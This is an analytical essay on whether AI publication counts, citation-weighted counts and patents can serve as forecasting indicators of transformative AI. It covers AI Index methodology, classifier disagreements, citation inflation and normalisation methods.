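# Publications, highly cited papers and patents as indicators of progress towards transformative AI

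## What would a good indicator of AI research have to do for a forecaster?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when, or whether, anyone will build it. Some look for clues in the papers that AI researchers publish, the citations those papers receive, and the patents that companies and universities obtain.

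The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which any of three kinds of system would satisfy. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second could do, at roughly the same cost as humans, the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time employment or more than half of its wages. The third is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Neither definition requires AI to have a humanlike mind or to be competent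 at everything.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar, and Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Other writers have used "transformative" more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels of transformation. A technology can irreversibly change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; spread through the whole economy, as electricity did; or alter the course of civilisation, as the industrial revolution did. Only the last level matches Karnofsky's meaning. The distinction matters when counting papers, because a large number of studies applying AI to medical scans may be good evidence that AI will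 spread through the economy but very weak evidence that it will alter the course of civilisation.

Forecasters of transformative AI care most about foundational breakthroughs, meaning research results that many later AI capabilities depend on. The standard example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most of today's large language models use.

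Forecasters use indirect signs partly because the alternatives also have problems. Expert opinion varies a great deal between surveys and between similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For the full automation of labour, which sounds almost identical, the median was 2116. Capability measures, such as scores on a standard test, directly measure what AI systems can do, but the report notes that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, after which scores no longer distinguish better systems. These measures also register an idea only once somebody has built a working system around it. Forecasters hope that counting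 papers and patents might reveal the idea earlier.

### Papers, patents and citations

AI researchers at universities, companies and public institutes commonly post their papers online as preprints, before any formal review, and submit them to conferences, whose reviewers accept or reject them some months later. So a paper can be public within weeks of the work being finished.

A citation is an entry in a later paper's reference list. It shows that the later authors thought the earlier work worth mentioning, but not why. They may have built on its method, used it as a baseline to beat, disputed it, or mentioned it because everyone in the field does. Citations also arrive after a delay, called the citation lag, because other people have to read the work, do something with it and publish their own papers.

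A patent is a legal document in which a government agency grants an inventor the right to exclude everyone else from making or using a specific new device or process for a fixed number of years (Griliches 1990, *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*). The inventor usually assigns this right to an employer. In exchange for the grant, the public gets a description of the invention. Patent offices now publish most applications 18 months after filing, and the grant may come years later. The patent lists related earlier patents and sometimes scientific papers. When a later patent lists an earlier one, the earlier one receives a forward citation.

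The standard for a patent is lower than the legal language suggests. About two out of three American applications in the 1970s ended in a grant, and Griliches guessed that the bar was probably about as high as for a scientific journal article. Counts of papers and patents therefore both include a great deal of minor work, which weakens them as indicators.

A total count of papers or patents gives each one equal weight, while a citation-weighted count gives more weight to those cited more often by later documents. A simpler variant counts only highly cited papers, meaning those above a stated cut-off, such as a fixed number of citations or a place among the top 1% most cited of their year.

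### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

AI research has inputs (mainly people, money and computing power), outputs (including papers and patents) and outcomes, which for a forecaster are the things AI systems become able to do. An indicator is an observable quantity used as a sign of one that nobody can observe directly. It is hard to decide which unobserved quantity papers and patents indicate.

The economist Jacob Schmookler ran into this problem in the 1950s. According to Griliches, Schmookler wanted to use patents as a measure of inventive output to explain the growing efficiency of the American economy, but the two series had little to do with each other. He kept using patents but reinterpreted them as an index of inventive activity, an input that could in principle be expressed in hours of work.

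Paper counts are ambiguous in the same way. If the number of AI papers triples, the field may have learned three times as much that year, or three times as many people may be working in it, each producing papers at the old rate. In the second case, the count indirectly measures the number of researchers.

Griliches set out a small model that makes the difference precise. Let *K* be the new knowledge that research adds in a period, which nobody can observe. Let *R* be spending on research, *P* the number of patents and *Z* some later benefit, such as productivity or profit. Then

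$$K = R + u$$

$$P = aK + v = aR + au + v$$

$$Z = bK + e$$

where *a* and *b* are constants and *u*, *v* and *e* are independent random terms. For AI one can read *R* as people, money and computing power, *P* as papers or patents, and *Z* as capability. The term to watch is *u*, the part of new knowledge that effort does not account for. A foundational breakthrough is a very large *u*: about the same staff and budget as the year before, and far more to show for it. The count *P* does contain *u*, but mixed with *v*, which covers everything that makes people publish or patent more or less for reasons unrelated to what they have found. If *v* is large compared with *u*, the forecaster may do better to ignore the documents and look at the budgets.

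Patents track research spending much more closely across companies than within one company over time. In the studies that Griliches reviewed, one typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other across companies at a given time, but only about 30% within the same company from year to year. He concluded that patent numbers are a much poorer guide to short-term changes in inventive output than to differences between firms. A forecaster of AI watches one field over time, so the weaker result is the relevant one. These figures are for American manufacturers several decades ago, and AI papers may behave differently, but the model gives no reason to expect that they will behave better.

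### Five tests

A count of papers or patents is useful to a forecaster to the extent that it tracks breakthroughs, is available soon, covers most of the relevant work, means the same thing from year to year, and is hard to inflate.

Tracking breakthroughs is the hardest thing for an indicator to do. A total count gives the transformer paper the same weight as the least-read paper of 2017. Patent researchers have long known about this problem, and some have appealed to the law of large numbers, arguing that with enough patents, the trivial and the valuable average out. That may be good enough for measuring ordinary invention, but it is little help in finding rare breakthroughs, because averaging hides them. The usual remedy is to weight each paper or patent by its citations.

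The remedy takes time. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions, and they want forecasters to follow several imperfect indicators in real time. That would be much easier with a total count of preprints than with a count that has to wait for citations, so the first two tests are hard to meet together.

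A count of papers or patents can miss relevant work or include irrelevant work. Some inventions can't be patented, firms choose not to patent others, and some results never become papers. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two researchers named as a milestone companies keeping their models internal to gain a competitive edge in research. If they are right, the amount outsiders can count could drop at the most important moment for a forecaster. Irrelevant work can also distort a count. American statisticians once found rapid growth in Japanese aircraft patents when Japan had hardly any aircraft industry, because they had assigned all engine patents to both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars. Anyone who counts AI papers must similarly decide whether to include, say, a hospital study that uses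 an off-the-shelf image classifier.

A good indicator has to be comparable across years. Griliches traced a fall in US patent grants in the 1970s to the Patent Office having less money to process applications, though people at the time worried that the country was running out of inventions. The share of domestic applications that succeeded had already risen from 58% in 1965 to 72% in 1967, too fast to plausibly reflect a change in the quality of American inventors. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, since in the period he covered France granted over 90% of applications and Germany 35%. A forecaster who sees a bend in a curve of papers or patents should first ask whether the people keeping the records changed something.

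Authors can inflate publication and citation counts by splitting one result into several papers or by citing themselves and their friends, and they have reason to when their careers depend on the numbers. Patents offer some protection because they cost money. Many countries charge renewal fees that rise with a patent's age, so owners let worthless ones lapse, though a rich company may keep paying for them. The labour of writing papers has limited their number, but this safeguard is getting weaker. Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, who disclose this and describe how human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Such a publication may be sound, but it no longer represents the same number of human hours, which makes paper counts a less reliable measure of input.

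### What forecasters have asked for

Professional AI forecasters have shown only moderate interest in such counts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi technique to draw up a research agenda. Experts answered a questionnaire, saw a summary of everyone's replies and then scored the items in the summary from 1 to 5. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered the questionnaire and 12 went on to score the items.

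One of the questions was which indicators are most useful. Experts rated it above average for both importance (4.10, against 3.83 for all questions) and feasibility of answering (3.89, against 3.35). The examples in its wording were computing power, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance, but not papers or patents. A related question, on how to judge whether a metric is informative at all, scored slightly higher for importance, at 4.2.

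The experts also rated scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific publications, as a method, grouped with similar kinds of data mining. It scored 3.67 for importance, almost the average for methods, and 4.0 for feasibility. Its importance scores varied more than those of any other statistical method that more than two experts rated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by the middling result, because forecasters of other technologies use these techniques widely, and they called for further work on using scientometrics to find indicators of AI progress. Only eight people scored the question on indicators and only six scored the method's importance, so small differences between scores mean little. The exercise does show that in 2020 a group of specialists thought publication data was easy to get but disagreed about how much it mattered.

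More recent lists put more weight on capability. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. In 22 of the interviews from 2026, researchers discussed what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, often together with task length.

### Whether there is a trend to see

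Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, raised a more basic doubt about every indicator. Forecasters can project world population because it is a number that rises from year to year, but there is no comparable number for the "transformativeness" of AI. He did not think that measures of how impressive AI systems are would provide one, since machines played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog, and researchers disagree about whether the same result is huge or trivial.

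His own reply was that people can still anticipate an unfamiliar future by tracking a related quantity. Water does not bubble at 70°F or at 150°F, but someone who sees the temperature rising on a thermometer has reason to expect bubbles. In January 2020 hospitals were not overflowing, but some people saw from the growth in COVID-19 cases that they might. For AI, he had in mind quantities such as the size and cost of models.

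Counts of papers and patents are harder to forecast from than temperatures or infection counts. Water boils at a known temperature, and doctors could soon estimate how many infections led to one hospital admission, but nobody knows how many papers it takes to produce a breakthrough, or whether such a number exists. It would therefore be a mistake to predict the date of transformative AI by extending a curve of AI publications, however smooth the curve.

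A forecaster can learn from a count without projecting it to a future date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a new line of research a 20% chance of proving foundational, and citations to it then double within a year. If citations double that fast for 60% of foundational lines and 20% of others, her odds triple from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability rises to about 43%. If citations double just as often for passing fashions as for real breakthroughs, her probability stays at 20%. The total number of AI papers could easily be just as uninformative, since it would grow in a boom whether or not anyone had found anything fundamental.

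## What does the total number of AI publications measure?

The best-known count of AI papers appears in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the *AI Index Report 2026*, the count rises from about 102,000 papers in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, with growth of 6.3% in the last year. According to the report, publication volume does not measure research quality, and databases do not list all research. What the count measures depends on several decisions by its compilers.

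### How to count a quarter of a million papers

Anyone counting AI publications must first choose a database. Since 2025 the AI Index has used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 245 million research publications that succeeded a discontinued Microsoft project (*OpenAlex Methodological note*, OECD's AI website). Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, is a commercial alternative. arXiv, where many AI researchers post preprints, covers far less, but authors label their papers by subject and volunteer editors check the labels. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, merges six databases into a collection of over 260 million publications.

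The compilers then have to decide which papers are about AI. Databases usually sort research into traditional disciplines such as biology or computer science. *New features*, a post from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), points out that there is no universally accepted way to identify AI papers. One approach is to search titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network". Another is to train a classifier, a model that learns from papers people have labelled and then labels the rest.

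The AI Index uses a classifier based on a map of 15,000 computer science topics. The classifier looks for exact topic names in a paper's title and abstract, then for words with related meanings, and then removes outliers and adds broader topics. Stanford HAI applies it only to papers that OpenAlex has labelled as computer science. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that this may undercount AI research in other fields, such as the social sciences.

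A count of publications can also include duplicates, since the same work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes finding them by matching records on six identifiers, including the paper's citations and its DOI, a permanent code for a document.

An annual count also has to assign each paper to a year. A preprint posted in November and presented at a conference the following July could count towards either year. Stanford HAI found that databases sometimes took until the middle of a year to capture all of the previous year's papers, so it ended the series in its 2025 AI Index at 2023. The 2026 edition ends at 2024. A total count doesn't have to wait for citations, but the latest figures in this one are still more than a year old when they come out.

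Stanford HAI counts a paper once for each country where one of its authors works. In the 2026 edition, 39% of the 2024 total has no known country, compared with 21% of the 2023 total in the previous edition. Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects a change in the database's records. The jump makes the national figures misleading, because China's share appears to fall from 23.2% to 17.8%. Among papers with a known country, China's share is 29.2% in both years.

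The split by venue has a similar problem. According to the chart in the 2026 edition, journals published about 124,000 of the 2024 papers, while conferences and preprint repositories had just over 62,000 each. (The accompanying text gives journals 62.8% of the total, but the chart's numbers work out at about 48%.) The conference share fell from 34.3% in the previous edition to 23.8% in this one. Researchers are very unlikely to have moved away from conferences that fast. Stanford HAI suggests that some papers still count as preprints because the database hasn't yet recorded where they were later published.

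### The total depends on what counts as AI

The method used to identify AI papers can affect the total more than several years of growth. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) tried four methods on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. Two were a keyword search and a classifier trained on arXiv's labels. The third, subject scores, compares a paper's text with descriptions of research fields. The fourth, citation clusters, groups papers by their citation links and includes a whole group if most of its papers appear to be about AI.

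| Method | AI papers found | Share of top AI conference papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% |
| Subject scores | 2.72 million | 44% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv labels | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 76% |

The four methods together picked out 5 million distinct papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000 of them, or 12%. Even methods with similar totals can count different papers. The subject scores and the classifier found almost exactly the same number of papers, yet only 56% of the papers on either list were also on the other.

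The conference column tests whether a method can find work that is very likely to be AI research. The keyword search missed half of it. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included many of the same papers. Some of its misses look reasonable, such as a study of the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, that appeared at a conference on the World Wide Web.

Schoeberl and colleagues also measured two kinds of error against arXiv's labels. Precision, *p*, is the share of the papers a method selects that really are about AI. Recall, *r*, is the share of all real AI papers that it selects. If the true number of AI papers is *N*, the method finds *rN* of them, and these make up a fraction *p* of its total *T*, so

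$$T = \frac{r}{p}N$$

The keyword search had a precision of 79% and a recall of 62%, so its total would be about 78% of the true number. The classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%, so its total would be within about 2% of the true number. Wrongly included papers partly offset missed ones, so a total can be nearly right even if many of the papers in it are not about AI.

Researchers change their vocabulary, so the errors in a keyword search can change over time and distort the trend. If the search's recall fell from 62% to 50% over a few years while its precision stayed the same, its total would drop by 19% even if the amount of research had not changed. Constant errors would do little harm to the trend, since they would shrink or inflate every year's total by the same proportion.

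This drift is a risk with the lists now in use. *Definition of the Research and Innovation Field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Beckert and Kroll, 2024), written for Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation, compares eight ways of defining AI research. A 2020 list from the OECD had 168 keywords, and its own expert reviewers found 39 of them somewhat general, including "robot" and "image processing". A list by other researchers left out "computer vision" because the term fell below their statistical threshold. Neither the OECD's list nor CSET's list of 104 English keywords included "transformer" or "large language models". Many papers on language models will still match an older term such as "natural language processing", but the gap matters to forecasters because a new line of research usually brings new terms.

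Automatic labelling can produce odd results. Beckert and Kroll searched for 2022 publications on "intersection over union", a measure of how well two areas of an image overlap. The OECD's online tool, which uses Scopus data, showed about 22,000, while OpenAlex, a much larger database, returned 2,204. The OECD tool also listed "Zebrafish" as a subtopic of AI. A classifier's accuracy can also depend on the source of its training labels. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a classifier on labels from a GPT chatbot. It reached 82% accuracy, nine percentage points higher than the classifier trained on arXiv's labels.

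The AI Index has changed how it counts AI publications. CSET supplied the data for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), revising its sources and classification between the two. Stanford HAI then switched to OpenAlex and its own classification.

| Edition | Data | Latest year | Papers in that year | Growth on previous year |
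|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET, English and Chinese | 2021 | almost 500,000 | not comparable |
| 2024 | CSET revised, English and Chinese | 2022 | about 242,000 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, English | 2023 | about 243,000 | 19.7% |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, English | 2024 | about 258,000 | 6.3% |

Read together, the headline figures from different editions wrongly suggest that AI research halved between 2021 and 2022. The 2024 edition's growth rate implies about 240,000 papers for 2021, less than half the number reported for that year in the previous edition, though a footnote describes the difference as slight. Comparing growth rates across editions is not much safer, because even the totals for 2022 differ between sources. The revised CSET data give about 242,000 papers, while OpenAlex gives about 203,000, working back from the 2025 edition.

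### What the growth consists of

Within one consistent series, the long rise in AI publications is too large to be an accident of definition. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. The figures imply that computer science as a whole grew by only about 23%, from roughly 472,000 papers to 581,000, while the number of AI papers more than doubled. If AI had kept its 2013 share, the 2023 total would have been about 126,000 AI papers instead of 243,000. More than four-fifths of the increase therefore came from AI's growing share of computer science.

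Stanford HAI mentions hardware, software engineering and human-computer interaction as areas that now contribute to AI. Some researchers in these areas have presumably switched to AI, while others probably do much the same work as before with a neural network added. The classifier goes by titles and abstracts, so it will also pick up papers that merely use AI vocabulary because it is fashionable.

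Applied work makes up a good part of the total. In the 2022 figures from Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index, process management is the fourth-largest named field, with about 12,000 AI papers, ahead of linguistics with about 7,000. Applied papers are better evidence of AI's spread through the economy than of progress towards transformative AI.

The total should also rise and fall with the number of researchers, particularly at universities. Academic institutions accounted for 68% of the 2024 papers with a known affiliation and companies for 11.5%, although companies produced more than 90% of the 2025 models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable. Doctoral students in machine learning usually write several papers before graduating, so when more students choose the subject, the total should rise within a few years.

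Conference attendance is a more direct, though rough, count of people. Stanford HAI records about 101,000 attendees in 2025 at the large AI conferences it tracks, but someone who attends three of them can be counted three times, and online meetings have raised the numbers in some years.

A breakthrough such as the transformer paper adds only one to the total for its year. Any larger effect comes later, as other people build on it, and even that can be hard to see in the total. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of papers labelled as generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, rose from about 13,000 to about 34,000. That is an increase of 21,000, while the total grew by only 15,000. One paper can have several labels, so the two increases can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that many authors moved into generative AI from other parts of the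 field.

Counting AI publications by topic is more informative than counting them all together, but a topic can also grow because it is fashionable. CSET has proposed combining publication data with benchmark results to check whether a fast-growing area is producing systems that perform better.

### Papers are becoming a poorer measure of effort

The total can stand in for the number of researchers only if each of them writes about the same number of papers every year. Write *P* for the total, *N* for the number of researchers and *q* for papers per researcher, sharing out the credit for joint papers so that nothing counts twice. Then

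$$P = Nq$$

The 6.3% growth in 2024 could mean that 6.3% more people were working in the field and publishing at the same rate as before. But if *q* had risen by 10% (a hypothetical figure), the same growth would mean that the number of researchers had fallen by about 3%. We can't tell from the total which of these happened.

Submissions to the big conferences have been growing faster than the total number of AI publications did in 2024. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, received 16,092 papers for 2026, 24% more than in 2025. The number of people able to do computer vision research is very unlikely to have grown that much in one year. Submissions to CVPR have more than doubled in five years. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, received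 more than 15,000 submissions in 2024, according to FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*.

Some of those submissions are papers that another conference has already rejected. CVPR accepted 4,089 papers for 2026 and rejected about 12,000, and authors commonly revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. Submission figures therefore overstate the amount of new work. One of CVPR's programme chairs put its acceptance rate consistently in the low to mid 20s per cent, so the number of accepted papers still rises roughly in line with submissions.

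A stable acceptance rate also gives researchers under pressure to publish a reason to write more papers. If each paper independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, someone who submits four has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. Language models have made papers easier to write. It is unclear from the submission figures how much of the recent growth is due to language models, since larger research groups and more students would also increase submissions.

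Databases and preprint sites may respond to papers written with language models by changing what they accept, which would also affect the count. In 2025 arXiv decided to accept review articles and position papers in computer science only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. Both kinds of paper are easy to produce with a language model because they don't require new experiments. Repositories supplied about a quarter of the AI Index total for 2024, so the rule could lower later totals even if researchers write as much as before.

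In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. At two papers a year each, 361 mathematicians would need a year to write that many. Most of the manuscripts would probably never enter the AI Index total, because Stanford HAI counts only papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science.

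## What changes when papers are weighted by citations?

Most computer science papers are rarely cited. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) gives citation figures for papers in DBLP, a catalogue of the field. Half of the conference papers from 2010 to 2014 had received no more than four citations, and three-quarters had received no more than 11. The most-cited paper had 16,712. A few papers like that raise the average to 13.3, so at least three-quarters of the papers are below average.

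*The skewness of computer science* (2009) found that 56% of conference papers had no citations, compared with 21% of journal articles. Citations were also more unequally distributed among conference papers, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for journal articles. The coefficient is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper has them all.

Even the best researchers write many papers that hardly anyone cites. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, looked at the Google Scholar records of world-leading scientists, most of them outside AI. On average, the most-cited 1% of a scientist's articles had 30% of the citations, and the least-cited half had 2.7%. Citations are also concentrated among papers that apply AI in other sciences. The most-cited fifth receive about 80% of the citations and the most-cited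 half about 95%, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024).

Weighting papers by citations keeps uncited papers from driving the trend. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers with an average of 13.3 citations each, and the next year it publishes 1,000 papers with the same average plus another 1,000 that are never cited. The total count doubles, but if each paper counts once, plus once for every citation, the weighted count rises by only 7%. Weighting doesn't establish whether the most-cited papers are also the real breakthroughs.

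### Four ways to weight

Different ways of weighting papers can give very different results. Suppose a field has *N* papers, where paper *i* has *c<sub>i</sub>* citations and all the papers together have *C*.

The linear weighted count adds up one point for each paper and one for each citation:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 + c_i) = N + C$$

The field-normalised count adjusts for the fact that some fields cite more than others. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, describe the usual method, which is to divide a paper's citations by the number one would expect, *e<sub>i</sub>*. The expected number is the average for all papers from the same field and year. Adding up the scores gives

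$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

A threshold count includes only the papers with at least *k* citations:

$$H_k = \text{number of papers with } c_i \ge k$$

A fixed-rank list contains the *K* most-cited papers of a year, such as the top 100. The result for a country or organisation *A* is its share of the list:

$$S_A = \frac{\text{papers by } A \text{ on the list}}{K}$$

The table uses an example field of six papers, small enough to check by hand. Country A wrote two of them, with 40 and 2 citations, and country B wrote four, with 10, 6, 2 and 0. That makes 60 citations, an average of 10 per paper. The threshold is 10 citations, and the list has two places. The last two columns show the results if, across the whole field, every paper receives twice as many citations, or if there are twice as many papers with the same spread of citations.

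| Measure | Country A | Country B | Whole field | Twice the citations | Twice the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Linear weighted count | 44 | 22 | 66 | 126 | 132 |
| Field-normalised count | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Papers with 10 or more citations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Places in the top two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Country B is ahead on the total count, country A is ahead on the linear and field-normalised counts, and they tie on the other two. All five results are correct, so the choice between them depends on what the ranking is for.

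The measures are less useful for judging how fast the field is progressing. The linear weighted count roughly doubles in each of the last two columns, but a forecaster who saw only that number couldn't tell whether the field had produced more papers or the same papers had received more citations. The threshold count has the same problem.

The field-normalised count for the whole field equals the total count in every column, because the expected number of citations is the field's own average, *C/N*, and dividing *C* by *C/N* gives *N*. Field normalisation can show which country's papers are cited more than average, but the field as a whole always matches its own average.

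A list of the year's 100 most cited papers has 100 entries however many breakthroughs the field made that year. Such a list can show how countries or organisations compare, but not whether progress is speeding up.

A fixed-rank list also becomes more selective as the field grows. In the last column, the only two papers with 40 citations are from country A, and they fill both places on the list. Country A's share of the list rises from half to all, although the average quality of each country's papers hasn't changed. Based on the AI Index totals, 100 papers were about 0.1% of the AI papers from 2013 and 0.04% of those from 2024.

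A forecaster could instead keep a single list of the most-cited papers from all years and track how often a new one joins it, but field size affects this measure too. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, describes Chu and Evans's study of 90 million papers, which found that as research in a field intensifies, new papers have a harder time gaining a large share of its citations. If the list changes slowly, breakthroughs may have become rarer, or there may just be too many papers for a new one to stand out.

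### Citations received equal references made

Since each citation is an entry in some paper's reference list, the citations received and the references made within the same body of literature must be equal in number. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, write the number of citations that the literature generates in year *t* as

$$C(t) \approx n(t)\,r(t)$$

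where *n* is the number of papers published that year and *r* is the average length of their reference lists.

If researchers go from publishing 100,000 papers a year with 20 references each to 250,000 a year with 30 references each, the number of papers grows by a factor of 2.5, but the number of citations grows from 2 million to 7.5 million, a factor of 3.75. The citation-weighted total therefore grows faster than the unweighted one, even if the rate of breakthroughs hasn't changed.

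A breakthrough mainly changes which papers get the citations. In the six-paper example, later work cited the papers 60 times. Suppose country A's best paper had been so important that it received 55 of those citations, leaving five for the others. The linear weighted count would still be 66, and the number of papers with at least 10 citations would fall from two to one, because the second most cited paper would now have five at most. A real breakthrough may also draw people into the field, whose papers will add more citations, but a fashion can have the same effect.

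The number of citations made each year has grown for decades. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) covers 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. In the natural sciences, the number of papers grew by about 3.3% a year and the number of references per paper by 1.8%. The total number of references, measured directly, grew by 5.6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. In the data that Petersen and colleagues used, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

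AI has grown faster than science as a whole. The AI Index's total for AI publications rose by an average of 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024. If the reference lists in AI papers also grew by 1.8% a year, the number of citations AI papers make each year would double about every seven years.

Reference lists seem to be getting longer in AI. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that they have grown steadily since 1965 in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. One likely reason is that there is more relevant work to cite. Another is that the field's main conferences relaxed their page limits, first allowing an extra page or two for references and eventually unlimited pages. A change in formatting rules can therefore raise citation counts across a field. In human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, papers at the CHI conference between 1981 and 2024 had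 an average of 48 references, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024).

The number of citations per paper also depends on how fast the field is growing. Suppose that each paper makes *r* references, that all of them go to papers in the same field published *a* years earlier, and that the number of papers grows at a yearly rate *g*. There are then (1 + *g*)<sup>*a*</sup> citing papers for each paper they can cite, and the average number of citations per paper is

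$$\bar{c} = r(1+g)^a$$

If every paper cites 20 papers from its own field, all published three years earlier, a paper in a field that isn't growing receives 20 citations on average. At 20% annual growth it receives about 35, and at 6% about 24. Growth in the AI Index total slowed by about that much between 2023 and 2024. If growth stayed at the lower rate, the average AI paper could end up with nearly a third fewer citations, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in quality. These numbers are only illustrative, because real papers cite work of many ages and from many fields.

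The threshold for a highly cited paper rises for the same reason. Pan and colleagues found that a paper from 1965 needed more than 50 citations after five years to be in the top 1% of its year, while a paper from 2000 needed more than 100. A fixed cut-off of 50 would have selected 1% of the 1965 papers but well over 1% of those from 2000. The share of natural science papers with no citations after five years also fell, from roughly 30% in 1980 to 10% in 2005. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found the same fall in every discipline it studied, using citations from the first two years.

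### What the corrections can and cannot fix

The simplest correction is to count only citations that arrive within a fixed period, such as five years after publication. This stops older papers from scoring higher just because they have had longer to be cited. But Petersen and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove citation inflation, since authors make more references in each new five-year period than in the one before.

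Economists deal with rising prices by converting old sums into today's money, and Pan and colleagues do much the same with citations. If a paper receives Δ*c<sub>t</sub>* citations in year *t*, its deflated total is

$$s = \sum_t \Delta c_t\,\frac{n(b)}{n(t)}$$

where *n(t)* is the number of papers published in year *t* and *b* is a base year. The reasoning is that each new paper can cite a given work only once, so *n(t)* is the largest number of citations that the work could receive that year. With the AI Index totals and 2024 as the base year, one citation from 2013 would count as about 2.5. When Pan and colleagues applied their correction to 551 biologists and physicists, it raised their citation totals by 31% on average, with the largest increases for people who had started their careers long ago.

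This deflator corrects for the number of papers but not for longer reference lists. In the earlier example, it would turn the 7.5 million citations into 3 million, still 50% more than the original 2 million. Dividing by the number of references instead would reduce the figure to 2 million. That makes it much fairer to compare the transformer paper with one from the 1990s, but the deflated total for the whole literature would be 2 million every year, whatever researchers discovered.

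Percentiles have a similar limitation. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes replacing the fixed citation cut-off with the number of citations needed to be in the top 1% or 10% of a field and year. *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024) cites a comparison by Dunaiski and Visser in which percentile scores were less affected by differences between fields and years than scores based on averages. A single very highly cited paper can't distort them either. Ties make it hard to select exactly 1%, but this matters less to a forecaster than the fact that the number of papers in the top 1% grows in proportion to the field. There would be about 1,020 top-1% AI papers for 2013 and 2,580 for 2024, simply because the total number of AI papers grew.

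*Citation score normalized by cited references (CSNCR)* (2016) proposes another correction, based on the number of references that papers in a field make. This adjusts for long reference lists but not for growth. In the simple model above, dividing the average number of citations by *r* leaves (1 + *g*)<sup>*a*</sup>, which depends only on the delay and the literature's growth rate.

The forecaster has to compare AI with something outside it, such as the whole of computer science, to get a number that could rise for a better reason. She then has to decide how broadly to define the field. Waltman and van Eck explain why no definition is objectively right. Papers on some topics receive more citations than others, and one can treat that difference as noise and correct for it. But subtopics differ too, and correcting for smaller and smaller differences eventually leaves nothing to measure. They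 consider the choice of how broadly to define a field a value judgement that should depend on the purpose of the analysis.

The choice of field matters a great deal if a breakthrough creates a new topic. Suppose that papers on the new topic receive 100 citations on average, while AI papers in general receive 20. A typical paper on the topic scores 5 if the field is AI and 1 if the field is the topic itself. Correcting with the narrower field therefore removes the surge of interest that the forecaster was looking for.

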